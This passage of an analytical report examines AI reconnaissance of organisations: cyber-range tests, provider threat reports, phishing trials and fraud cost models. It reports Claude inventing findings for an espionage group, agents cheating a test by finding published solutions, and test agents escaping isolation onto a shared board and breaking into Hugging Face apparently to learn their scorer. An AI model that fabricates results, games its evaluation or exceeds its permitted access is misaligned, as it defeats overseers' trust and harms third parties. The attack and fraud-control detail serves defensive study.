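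The plan helped less in the harder scenario. No model completed more than six of the ten tasks, and Sonnet 4.5 used more tokens with the plan than when working autonomously. Mamun and colleagues conclude that forming a plan was often less difficult for the agents than carrying out the steps and checking whether they had worked, particularly when the agents needed another account's credentials.

Several agents acted as if they had credentials that they had failed to obtain. In one run, Sonnet 4.5 reused an administrator's password on a new machine, where it was invalid, and did not reach the goal. A language model makes a similar mistake when it draws the textbook version of a process instead of the one recorded in the log. The password error was apparent at once because the machine refused the login, but an error in a diagram of a purchasing process can go unnoticed until somebody relies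 on it.

Mamun and colleagues scored the completed tasks but not the agents' graphs, so the accuracy of those maps is unknown. The success rates are out of date because all the models are from late 2025 and later models solve longer tasks. There appears to be no repeat of this three-way comparison with the later models.

### When somebody defends the network

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran AI attackers in the same networks with and without AI defenders. The attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, received an entry point but no map of the network or passwords for its machines.

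One undefended run shows a fairly clear mapping failure. In a range with 30 machines, the attacker captured 20 of 30 flags and missed the other ten because it never discovered the connection to the database servers. When the researchers placed a defender on one of those databases, which the attacker hadn't found, the attacker again captured 20 flags.

Another range was modelled on a technology company and had about 20 machines. The attacker discovered 13 of them and took control of 11 without exploiting any software flaws. It used default or reused passwords and legitimate administrative tools, so most of the work was learning what each credential gave access to.

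The defenders started with the information the attacker lacked, including administrative passwords. In the company range and in one that simulated two linked organisations, they also had a full description of the network and a 30-minute head start.

| Range | No defender | With Opus 4.6 defending |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 flags |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 flags |
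| Technology company | 11 machines in 4 h 11 min | 6 machines in 12 h 9 min |
| Two linked organisations | 16 machines in about 48 h | 0 machines in 6 h 53 min |

The zeros in the first two rows required defenders on every machine. With a defender on only one machine, the attacker still captured 4 of 6 flags in the small range and 18 to 21 of 30 in the large one. The full defence of the 30 machines worked by making every server unreachable. In a company, this would also have cut off customers and staff, but the experiment had no such users and scored only the flags.

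The other two rows rest on very few runs, and their conditions weren't quite equal. In the technology company, the 11 machines come from the attacker's more successful undefended run of two. The other undefended run also ended with six machines taken, although crashes had put some workstations out of reach. In the two linked organisations, the 48 hours cover several undefended sessions, while the defended attack stopped after less than seven hours. The attacker had taken three machines in an undefended session of about four hours, so the defence probably helped, but the fall from 16 to zero exaggerates the effect. A smaller model defending the technology company made no difference to the number of machines lost.

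In the defended run at the technology company, the defender's own security work left a trace that the attacker found. The defender changed the domain's passwords but left the monitoring system on its factory settings. That system had logged the commands that changed the passwords, and the attacker found one of the new passwords there.

### What the simulated companies lack

Organisations consist of more than accounts and machines. The published accounts of these tests mention very little of the rest.

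| Test | Staff | Approvals | Business documents | Ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's capture-the-flag tasks | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| The Last Ones | No active defenders | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Zero Energy | No real users or security team | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| *Autonomous Adversary* | An administrator's open session | None reported | Protected target files | None reported |
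| *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* | User accounts and AI defenders | None reported | Mail systems, contents not described | None reported |

User accounts are a poor substitute for the people who use them. The technology company in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* had 22 user accounts, but real staff may notice an intruder, for example by asking a colleague why somebody has just changed their password. They also create access paths that appear in no list of permissions, such as when they share a password with a deputy who covers for them while they are away.

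The lack of approvals matters even for the technical map. In many companies, a manager and the IT department must approve a request for administrator rights. An agent in a range can change those rights as soon as it is technically able to. The test therefore doesn't measure whether the agent understands that another person would normally have to agree, or that a change without a matching request might look suspicious.

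Ordinary traffic, such as messages and repeated logins, can show an observer which accounts work together, but it can also hide the few useful records among thousands of routine ones. It also makes an intruder harder for defenders to spot. An agent that maps a network without this traffic has neither the extra evidence nor the noise, and it isn't obvious which absence matters more.

Business documents might change an agent's behaviour considerably. In a commercial training network that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used, a team of agents searched for published solutions and found some. The researchers accepted only 14 of the team's 19 flags. This was cheating in a test, but it suggests that agents will read about a network instead of exploring it when they can. A company's network diagrams and purchasing policy could offer a similar shortcut.

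Over two weeks, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of AISI's own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. This was closer to a working organisation than a capture-the-flag or cyber-range test, because the copy's settings came from AISI's actual work. But the models had help from the people who ran the platform, and AISI didn't test whether the models could work out who approves changes to it.

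### From access paths to approval chains

An agent that can take control of a company's machines can probably also read the policies, tickets and event logs stored on them. A strong result in a range therefore makes it more likely that an intruder's agent could obtain this material, but it doesn't show that the agent could reconstruct workflows from it any better. Earlier experiments measured how much of a workflow language models can reconstruct once they have such material.

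Some approval authority is also stored as a permission. Payment software may have a list of accounts that can release a transfer, and an agent with administrative control could read that list instead of inferring it. Unlike email networks, the list would show whose account the software accepts, but it would not show how people use that authority in practice.

Some of the reasoning used in these tests may also carry over to reconstructing a purchasing process. In Zero Energy, the Astra models formed hypotheses and combined clues from different systems, and those skills would be useful for that task. But the models could test their ideas on machines that mostly gave quick and repeatable responses. A finance department may answer slowly and inconsistently, and an observer can ask it far fewer questions.

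These scores don't show whether an agent can reconstruct an approval chain, because it can get full marks in any of these ranges without learning who approves anything. In the invented example, it would reach the payment server without ever opening the purchasing folder. A direct test would put a working purchasing process into a range, with simulated staff and some undocumented habits. Researchers would ask the agent for both the access path and the approval chain, and could score each against the correct answer. No published test of this kind has turned up, so even a perfect record on Zero Energy wouldn't show whether the same model could predict who would question an unusual payment.

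## AI reconnaissance in documented operations and incidents

Spies and criminals have used AI agents to map real companies' networks. Most of what is publicly known about this comes from the companies that run the models, because they can read what users asked for and what the models did. Their reports contain a lot about systems, passwords and job titles, but very little about how victims make decisions.

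### The GTG-1002 campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

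People chose the targets and misled Claude about the purpose of the work, and Claude then did most of the mapping. In one of the successful intrusions, it found the internal services, worked out the network's layout and picked out valuable systems, including databases and "workflow orchestration platforms" (programs that run automated jobs in a set order). It also catalogued hundreds of services and access points at other targets.

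Claude also mapped access paths by trying stolen credentials on different systems and recording which credentials opened which services, and with what privileges. The result was similar to the table that led from the purchasing clerk's account to the payment server. Anthropic calls these maps comprehensive, but hasn't published one or compared one with the victim's real network.

Of the items on Claude's list, only the workflow platforms might have contained a victim's decision rules. Anthropic doesn't say that Claude read any rules there, or that the group was looking for them. According to Anthropic, Claude searched one technology company's databases for proprietary information and sorted the results by their value as intelligence.

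The group's operators kept three kinds of decision for themselves: whether to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen credentials to go further into a network, and which data to take and keep. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on it. The report describes the attackers' approval chain more fully than any victim's.

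Anthropic attributes 80 to 90% of the tactical work to Claude, based on the speed, volume and pattern of its requests, but doesn't say what counts as a unit of work. Because Claude made several requests a second at the busiest times, counting requests would attribute nearly all the work to Claude, however important the few human decisions were. Measured by time, the human share in the two examples is between about 1% and 14%, but that excludes choosing targets and building the software that directed Claude.

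Claude also hindered the group by often overstating its findings and sometimes inventing data. For instance, it claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic gives no error rate, but says the operators had to check all claimed results carefully, and in November 2025 it considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The maps Claude kept for the operators may therefore have contained errors too. They still seem to have been useful, because the records let operators take over from one another, and there are signs that the group passed its access on to other teams.

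Anthropic presents the campaign as a step up from an extortion case earlier that year, described in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). In that case, one criminal used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude scanned thousands of possible entry points and later analysed stolen financial records to estimate how much ransom each victim might pay. This required some understanding of each victim's finances, but not of who could authorise payment.

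The two reports describe the criminal's role differently. In August Anthropic wrote that Claude had made both tactical and strategic decisions, but in November it wrote that people had still been "very much in the loop". Both can be true, since a person can direct an operation and leave many of its choices to a model, but the difference shows that these descriptions don't measure autonomy on a common scale.

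### Later cases and the measurement of uplift

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. All of it involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more capable Fable and Mythos, except for one case of copying a model's abilities. Six of the cases involved mapping organisations or their suppliers.

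| Case | Who | What they mapped | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian espionage group | Email and remote-access systems of Ukrainian government bodies; suppliers behind a drone's vision system | Chose each target and adjusted the automated workflows |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Victims' cloud systems, and routes from software suppliers to their customers' data | Set general goals and often left the details to AI |
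| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Exposed systems of foreign governments and Chinese companies | Developed the tools, used the results and took part in intrusions |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminal | Systems of about 30 AI companies | Set the scope for each target |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist | Systems of European political parties, media and think tanks | Assigned work to AI agents, which then needed little supervision |
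| GTG-17003 | Chinese defence-intelligence writer | Published ownership of weapons suppliers | Directed the research over dozens of sessions |

Most of the documented reconnaissance is technical mapping. In the ShinyHunters cases, the operators often didn't understand the victim's systems and relied on AI to make sense of them. In one breach, they went from a single stolen developer credential to full administrative control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they broke into a software supplier and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. A customer's own list of permissions might not have shown this route, because it ran through the supplier.

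GTG-20006 copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and, in a separate campaign, took mail records from at least eight organisations. It used AI to help extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29. APT29 read internal wikis in the SolarWinds compromise.

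The Enron studies suggest that mailboxes like these could reveal rank and perhaps some approvals, but Anthropic doesn't report that the group used them to work out who answers to whom. The group may have wanted the contents, such as drone designs and diplomatic correspondence, and an organisation chart is of limited use for obtaining those.

Some attackers now check their models' claims automatically. GTG-50020's system retested each reported way in before adding it to a report, and the hacktivist's agents vetted findings from different AI models. This probably reduces the kind of error that affected GTG-1002, at least for claims about access. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 target organisations, though Anthropic doesn't say how much the mapping helped.

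The report's closest example of workflow reconstruction did not involve hacking. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to work out how European goods were reaching Russia despite trade controls. The manager wanted to copy the route, which Claude traced through a Chinese export firm, a Hong Kong intermediary and an unauthorised Russian distributor, with the costs and routing steps. Anthropic doesn't say what evidence Claude used or whether the reconstruction was right.

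Anthropic defines *uplift* as how much more harm an attacker causes with AI than without it, and considers it in terms of speed, scale and depth. That is a sensible definition, but it compares two quantities and Anthropic can observe only one of them. The three hours in the ShinyHunters case are the time with AI. If the same people would otherwise have needed two days, AI made them 16 times faster. If they already had good software and would have needed four hours, it saved them an hour. (Both alternatives are invented.)

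The written case studies give many times and victim counts but no comparable figures for the same attackers working without AI. Anthropic judges that a year earlier these campaigns would have required many skilled operators. That may well be right, particularly for the hacktivist, who built and ran everything alone, but it is an expert's estimate rather than a measured difference. Depth would be the most relevant of the three measures for workflows, since it could include how well an attacker understands a victim, but it is also the hardest to quantify.

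More autonomy does not necessarily mean more harm. Anthropic notes that people directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. Across the cases, people also kept control of choosing targets, reviewing results and turning them into money.

### Asking a chatbot about the target

Google has published more about an earlier stage, when attackers are still outside an organisation and want to know whom to approach. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* covers the last months of 2025. It reports that UNC2970, a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters, used Google's Gemini to research major cybersecurity and defence companies and map specific technical jobs and their salaries. That information is enough for a fake recruiter to make a believable offer to the right engineer without knowing who approves anything at the company.

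Another group, Temp.HEX, based in China, used Gemini and other AI tools to compile details about individuals, some of them in Pakistan, and to gather what Google calls "operational and structural data" on separatist organisations in several countries. Google doesn't explain what the structural data covered, which could be anything from a list of branches to a chain of command. Google saw no attack that followed directly from this research, although the group soon included similar targets in Pakistan in a campaign.

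The link between research and attack is clearer for a third group, UNC6418. It used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards Google saw it send phishing messages to all of those accounts. However, an address list is a very simple map of an organisation, and the group might have been able to compile it with a search engine.

The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers asked models about large companies' relationships with outside firms and for detailed hierarchies of particular departments, especially finance, internal security and human resources. Google says this information helps attackers write convincing phishing messages to people with administrator rights or access to sensitive data. Many workflows also require approval from these departments.

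Google doesn't name the attackers, say how many there were or report whether the hierarchies were correct. The requests show what attackers want to know, but they don't show that the attackers found it out.

The same edition describes a group with suspected links to China that used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and a cybersecurity platform in East Asia. One agent kept a graph of the target's internet-facing systems and used it to decide what to examine next. As in the simulated networks, the graph recorded machines and services, not people.

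In a discussion of how well models find flaws in software, Google also writes that leading models "struggle to navigate complex enterprise authorization logic". This logic is the code that checks whether a user may do something. Google gives no test result for the claim, and it is not evidence that models can't work out which manager approves a purchase.

### What the providers can and cannot see

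Google and Anthropic reached different conclusions about roughly the same period. Anthropic called GTG-1002 a "fundamental shift" in how advanced attackers use AI. Google wrote in February that it had not yet seen government-backed groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities". Each company mainly sees how its own models are used, so both may have described their evidence fairly. By May, Google was also reporting a move towards agents that carry out several stages of an attack.

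When an attacker uses several models, each provider sees only part of the work. Temp.HEX used several models, as did a Chinese researcher described in Anthropic's September report, who ran a private model alongside Claude to build targeting software. If an intruder used Claude to copy a company's mail and a private model to read it, Anthropic would see the theft but not the reconstruction of the company's workflows. Anthropic says the GTG-1002 case probably reflects how attackers use other leading models too, which is plausible, but Anthropic can't confirm it from its own data.

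The providers also choose what to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel it found, not typical ones. An attacker who asks a chatbot which director handles supplier payments is unlikely to appear in such a selection. The provider might not recognise the question as reconnaissance, since salespeople and job applicants ask the same thing. Google similarly says that UNC2970's research was hard to distinguish from ordinary professional research. The absence of approval chains from these reports is therefore only weak evidence that attackers aren't mapping them.

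Even for its own model, a provider knows about some events only from the attacker's words or the model's output. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic reports that the operators claimed they could remotely control car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Claude invented results for GTG-1002, so its records of an intrusion need checking against the victim's systems. Anthropic confirmed a handful of GTG-1002's intrusions, but readers can't inspect the logs or the maps.

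Providers also have a commercial interest in showing that they catch abuse, and perhaps in showing that their models are powerful. Anthropic's account of Claude's fabrications is more credible because a company mainly advertising its model would have had little reason to include it. The large claims about speed and labour deserve more caution, since no outsider has measured them.

### Hugging Face and the scorer

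In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents in a test of their hacking ability, and no criminal or spy was behind them. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in four days earlier.

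METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answer keys. A scorer is the software that determines whether an attempt has succeeded, so it contains a decision rule, much like a program that approves or rejects refunds. If METR is right, the agents attacked a real company partly to learn the rule by which another organisation would judge their work.

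The word "seemed" is important because investigators have to infer an agent's purpose from its actions and written reasoning. They can record the actions fairly precisely, but the reasoning may not be a faithful account of what drove its behaviour. The 700 agents may also have had more than one purpose. METR's finding is about what the agents were trying to achieve, and doesn't establish how accurately they worked out the scorer's rules.

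The incident is poor evidence about what attackers do, because nobody had asked the agents to spy on Hugging Face's business. It does show that an AI system can carry out reconnaissance unasked while pursuing a task. The evidence is also better in one respect than in most criminal cases. OpenAI ran the agents itself, so neither it nor the outside organisation that investigated had to guess what an unknown attacker was doing on another company's model.

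### Stolen mailboxes and payment approvers

The documented case closest to AI reconstruction of an approval chain comes from payment fraud. EvilTokens is a subscription service that criminals use to break into Microsoft email accounts and then decide what to do with them. Morag (2026), in *What is EvilTokens?*, writes that the service uses AI to analyse the stolen mail and prepare fraudulent messages. It searches for invoices and pending payments and identifies suppliers, decision-makers and the people who approve payments. According to Morag, it also maps "approval workflows".

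This combines a private record of real cases, a model that can read it and an attacker with an obvious use for the result, which is almost exactly the combination that the reports from Anthropic and Google lack. It would also remove much of the human work, because the criminal would no longer have to read thousands of emails to learn how a company pays its bills.

Morag, a researcher at the security company Flare, doesn't show a map of approval workflows that EvilTokens produced or compare one with a victim's actual rules. He warns that some of the service's newer functions are still only claimed by its operators, but doesn't say whether this mapping is one of them. Flare sells monitoring of the criminal channels where such services advertise, so it has an interest in the threat being serious. Morag also cites the security company Huntress, which counted 344 organisations affected in a 16-day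 wave. That count measures how far the phishing spread, and nobody has reported how many of the 344 organisations had their payment approvers identified by the service.

Other security companies support parts of the account. Cisco Talos' *Artoken inside an EvilTokens affiliate panel targeting Microsoft 365* summarises Sekoia's finding that EvilTokens uses AI to score the financial exposure of each stolen mailbox and draft three possible frauds for it. Eye Security describes a phishing kit that uses AI to map an organisation's payment flows, invoices and outstanding balances. Atos' *From prompt to phish* describes a component called Shikamaru that appears to map relationships in stolen email and rank the most promising targets. It isn't clear how many of these accounts describe separate products, so they shouldn't count as four independent confirmations.

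Taken together, this evidence makes it fairly likely that criminals use AI to find payments and the people connected with them. That is not the same as reconstructing an approval chain, because a payment flow or a list of approvers may not show who approves first or when another person must sign.

A single mailbox also gives a partial view. Suppose that in the ten purchases, the manager approves by email and the finance controller approves in the accounting software. The clerk's mailbox could then contain ten approvals from the manager and none from finance, so an AI system that read every message correctly would still miss the finance approval. If it also had the manager's mailbox, it might find a reference to the controller.

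These accounts from AI companies and security companies document the mapping of networks and access paths, some research into hierarchies and job roles, and a criminal service that is said to identify approvers. None documents a complete approval chain that AI reconstructed and somebody then checked. Investigators could get better evidence by obtaining a stolen-mailbox analysis from a service like EvilTokens and asking the victim who really had to approve the payments, to see how much of the chain the service had right.

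## What a map of the approval chain is worth to an attacker

To a criminal, a complete and accurate map of how a company approves payments would be worth the extra money it let them steal, compared with the usual methods. No published measurement of that difference has turned up. Fraud statistics record losses but not what the thieves knew, and the closest trials measure the value of knowing things about a person, such as a hobby or a research subject.

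### Four possible gains

A map may help an attacker choose a target. In the ten purchases described earlier, an attacker who went by volume of contact would probably have picked the clerk instead of the finance controller, who decided on the largest orders. Choosing the right company may matter more than choosing the right person within it, because a company that pays on one signature is an easier victim than one that needs three, and a rough map is enough to show that difference.

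A map can also make a fraudulent request more plausible. Staff compare new requests with the ones they are used to, so a request is more convincing if the supplier is familiar and the apparent approver really has authority over that kind of purchase. The map can help with timing too, because an invoice raises fewer questions in the week when that supplier usually bills, and a deputy may know less about a purchase than the manager who is on holiday. Logs and calendars contain this kind of information, but an organisation chart doesn't.

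The attacker may also make fewer mistakes that staff can detect. This benefit depends most on the map being accurate. If a language model has filled in the textbook version of a process rather than the company's own, the attacker's request may refer to a form the company has never used. In that case, a vaguer request would have been safer for the attacker.

State-linked groups profile organisations mainly for espionage, and the gain from that is hard to measure in money. Payment fraud is easier to assess because the losses are in dollars.

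### Losses from business email compromise

In *business email compromise*, an attacker emails somebody while posing as a trusted party, such as a supplier or a chief executive, to get them to send money or data. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), victims reported losses of just over $3 billion to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, more than for any other type of crime except investment fraud.

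| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

Only 135 of the 2025 complaints referred to AI. Their losses came to $30.3 million, about 1% of the total. PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025* explains that IC3 counted a complaint as AI-related only if the person filing it mentioned AI, so the true share is almost certainly higher. The figure is almost useless for measuring AI's role in reconnaissance, because a victim may suspect that AI wrote an email or cloned a voice but can't see whether a model read the company's stolen mail beforehand.

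The victims also include people with no approval chain to map, such as home buyers who receive false instructions for paying the seller. People aged 60 or over filed 4,566 of the 2025 complaints and account for more than a third of the increase since 2024. Some of them may have been reporting for a business, but the totals are still only a loose measure of fraud against organisations.

In one of the better-documented cases, a city government in Oregon reported a loss of over $6 million in April 2025. The payment instructions were false, and the check on them before the wire went out failed to catch this. The money was recalled because of a control outside the city's approval chain. A month earlier, the FBI had got banks to freeze the receiving account after false instructions directed over $1.3 million to it from a home buyer in Missouri. The receiving bank therefore asked the city's bank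 to confirm the instructions, and the city's bank recalled the wire. Even a perfect map of the city's approvals would not have warned the thieves about the freeze. The FBI's account doesn't cover what the thieves knew about the city or whether they used AI.

### What personal details add to a phishing email

In the largest of three recent trials, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues measured real clicks on test emails sent to 7,741 addresses at a German university as part of its security training (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*). A program searched the web for each address and found public information linked to 4,010 of them. For 3,310 of these people, language models running on the researchers' own hardware turned the first few search results into a profile and wrote a personalised email, typically about academic business such as a conference. Most of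 the other staff received one of two generic emails, one written by GPT-4o and the other by hand.

The personalised emails had a click rate of 10.0%, against 3.7% for GPT-4o's generic email and 4.1% for the handwritten one. Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation "almost triples" the click rate, but most of the generic emails went to people without public information, who may differ in other ways from those with it. The researchers also sent the generic emails to some people with public information, which allows a fairer comparison.

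| Public information about the recipient | Personalised by AI | Generic, by AI | Generic, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None found | not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Much | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

On average across the three groups with public information, people clicked on personalised emails about 1.5 times as often as on the AI-written generic email and about 2.1 times as often as on the human-written one. These figures are rough because each generic email's click rate in each group comes from only about 100 people. The emails also differed in subject, with one generic email about a password and the other about a survey.

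For the people with the most public information, the personalised email did barely better than the generic ones. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased longer profiles more and kept fewer concrete details from them. A researcher who wrote 100 emails by hand, with five minutes for research and two for writing, achieved 24.2% using the same kind of public information. Using a few facts well therefore seems to have mattered more than having many.

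The AI emails each cost about three cents and took about 45 seconds of computing. The university had set its spam filter to let the test emails through, which a criminal couldn't count on. But it had also warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably reduced clicks.

A much smaller trial is more informative about mistakes. Maroni built an automated pipeline for *Artificial Scams*, a master's thesis from Milan. It starts with only an email address, looks for the owner's social media profiles and writes an email on a subject that should interest them. Eight of 28 students clicked on their personalised email, while one of 28 clicked on a generic one. The two groups weren't really comparable. The first had signed up through a form sent to students on cybersecurity and machine-learning courses, while the second came from a list supplied by the university's IT department and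 got its emails about three weeks later.

Comparisons within the first group avoid that problem. None of the five students whose name the email got wrong clicked, compared with eight of the 23 whose name it got right. This would happen about 16% of the time even if the name made no difference, so it is only weak evidence that the name matters. The evidence that a relevant subject matters is stronger. Seven of the 14 students who got a relevant subject clicked, compared with one of the 14 who didn't, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction less than 2% of the time.

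Mistakes also drew attention, as two students replied to point out errors, one in the name and the other in a supposed interest. In a separate test of the pipeline, Maroni found that 85.5% of the chosen subjects suited the profile the pipeline had found, but only 50.5% suited the real person. The pipeline had often found somebody else's profile and written a coherent email from it. An attacker with a coherent but wrong map of a purchasing process would have the same problem.

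The third study, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026), collected only ratings. It had five language models write 17,916 emails based on 200 public Instagram profiles, but sent none to the profiles' owners. Other language models judged the emails, and 70 people recruited online rated a sample for suspiciousness from 1 to 5. The AI emails averaged 2.75, compared with 4.44 for real phishing emails from an industry database. Each AI email cost between $0.002 and $0.004.

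The raters didn't know the people in the profiles, so they couldn't tell which details were false. Many probably were, because Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues found that most of the names and organisations in the emails were invented, and only one or two details came from the person's posts. The comparison also favours the AI emails, because the real phishing emails came from a database of reported phishing and somebody had presumably already found them suspicious. Participants who saw the AI emails even gave ordinary office emails from Enron a higher average suspicion score, 3.11, so the scale may partly measure how odd a message looks out of context.

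None of these studies tested whether knowing a workflow helps an attacker. Knowing that someone works on robotics may get them to open an invitation, but it doesn't help an attacker get a payment approved by a manager, a finance controller and a payments officer. The outcomes also differ, because one person can click on a link in a few seconds, whereas a fraudulent payment may need several people to miss the problem. The closest evidence may be an older result that Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues cite, in which information from social networks raised phishing success from 16% to 72%. That suggests that knowing who deals with whom can help an attacker a great deal, although knowing someone's friends is different from knowing an organisation's approval rules.

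### Three controls and an invented calculation

A simple model shows how knowledge of a workflow might matter when several people check a payment. Suppose a false request has to get past an approver who judges whether it looks normal, a clerk who compares it with earlier orders, and a call to the supplier on a number already on file. Each control lets through 20% of the attempts by someone who knows nothing about the company, and the three are independent. The share of attempts that succeed is

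$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.8\%$$

Suppose a map raises the first two figures to 60%. The third stays at 20%, because knowing that the call will happen doesn't let an attacker answer the supplier's phone. If the map somehow weakened all three controls, each would let through 60%.

$$0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.2 = 7.2\% \qquad 0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 21.6\%$$

Out of 1,000 attempts, 8 succeed without the map, 72 succeed if the map weakens two controls, and 216 succeed if it weakens all three. Each control that the map weakens triples the success rate.

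All these figures are invented, and tripling the pass rate at each control may overstate the map's effect. In the fairer comparison from the German university, personal details multiplied clicks by about 1.5 to 2.1. If the map doubled the pass rate at two controls instead of tripling it, 3.2% of attempts would succeed.

In many offices the two checks are not independent, because the second person signs whatever the first has signed. If the clerk lets through 90% of what the approver has passed, whether or not the attacker has a map, an uninformed attempt succeeds 3.6% of the time and an informed one 10.8%. This company is easier to rob than the first one, with or without a map. The map multiplies the success rate by three here instead of nine, because a weak control also lets through more attackers who have no map. But it still adds slightly more successes than at the first company, 72 per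 1,000 attempts instead of 64.

The 20% may also be an average over very different companies. In an extreme case, one company in five lets everything through and the others stop everything. Uninformed attempts would then succeed 20% of the time instead of 0.8%, and a map would be useful only for finding the careless companies. Assuming independence also excludes cases where suspicion spreads, as when a clerk who notices something odd warns the payments officer.

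The model also assumes that the map is right. Suppose a wrong map always gives the attacker away, and a correct one weakens two controls. A map that is correct only one time in nine then gives the attacker a 0.8% chance of success (a ninth of 7.2%), the same as having no map. Even an unreliable AI map could therefore be worth using, but only if failed attempts had no consequences. A failed attempt may put the whole office on guard or lead a bank to freeze the receiving account.

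### The case that cheap maps expose smaller organisations

Studying a company by hand takes time, so it pays only when the potential theft is large. Suppose mapping one company costs a criminal $500 in labour and raises the chance of success from 0.8% to 7.2%. That gain of 6.4 percentage points is worth paying for only if a successful fraud brings in more than about $7,800. If a language model does the same job for $5, the threshold falls to about $78. (Both costs are invented.) Many small businesses, schools and charities that were not worth studying by hand could then become worthwhile targets for a tailored attack.

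This argument holds even if the AI is worse than a person. At the German university, the researcher who wrote emails by hand needed 11 hours and 40 minutes to get 24 clicks. In the same time, the automated system could have written about 930 emails, which would have brought in about 93 clicks at its measured click rate.

Criminals may also steal mailboxes faster than they can read them. Huntress counted 344 organisations affected by the EvilTokens wave. If one person needed a working day to learn how each organisation pays its bills, covering them all would take well over a year. The criminals would probably leave much of the mail unread or look only at the largest companies. If a model read all of it, smaller companies would no longer be protected by being overlooked.

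The average loss per complaint to the FBI fell by about 10% between 2023 and 2025. This is weak evidence that criminals are moving to smaller victims, because a larger share of home buyers among the complainants or better reporting of small losses could also have lowered the average.

### The case that criminals already know enough

Business email compromise brought in almost $3 billion in 2023, before AI agents could do much of this work. A criminal who has broken into a mailbox can read the current invoices, see how the supplier writes and find out who usually replies. These details are a better guide to the next payment than a general map of the company's workflows, and collecting them may take an afternoon. Some frauds require even less information. To deceive a home buyer, a criminal mainly needs to know that a sale is about to close and who is handling it.

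The rest of the work is harder to automate by reading, and a better map of the victim's approvals doesn't help with it. The criminal still has to get into the mailbox, find a bank account that can receive the money, and move the money on before anyone freezes it. In the Oregon case, the thieves directed over $6 million to an account that had already received wires from other victims and that the bank had frozen. That suggests usable accounts were scarce, at least for this group. In 2025, IC3's recovery team acted in 3,900 incidents of various kinds and got banks to freeze 58% of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal.

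If reconnaissance takes up a share *r* of the work behind each fraud, and the chance of success stays the same, making it free raises the number of frauds that a group can attempt by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{1-r}$$

If reconnaissance is a tenth of the work, eliminating it would let the group attempt about 11% more frauds. It would have to be half the work for the number to double. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues similarly expect that once AI has made phishing emails easy to write, the main difficulty will be getting them past spam filters. In some places, though, filters may not be much of an obstacle. When Czybik and colleagues tested the university's filter on 3,949 of their emails, it flagged only one.

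AI mapping of an approval chain probably adds little for criminals who steal a few mailboxes from large victims, because they have time to read the mail themselves. Public sources rarely contain approval rules, so even with a cheap model, attackers can't map a small company's approval chain without first getting in. Mapping seems most likely to help criminals who have stolen more mail than they can read, such as those running a service that steals hundreds of mailboxes at once. Nobody has published how often criminals are in that position.

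### What would decide between them

A trial could directly measure how much an AI-made map helps an attacker. Companies that had agreed in advance would let testers send false payment requests through their real approval process, with the payment itself blocked. Some testers would get no map, some a map that a person had made from a mailbox in a fixed time, and the rest a map that AI had made from the same mailbox. The comparison between the human and AI maps matters most, because both sides already accept that an informed attacker does better than an ignorant one. The testers would also record which control stopped each request, to show whether the map made any difference at the controls it should have weakened.

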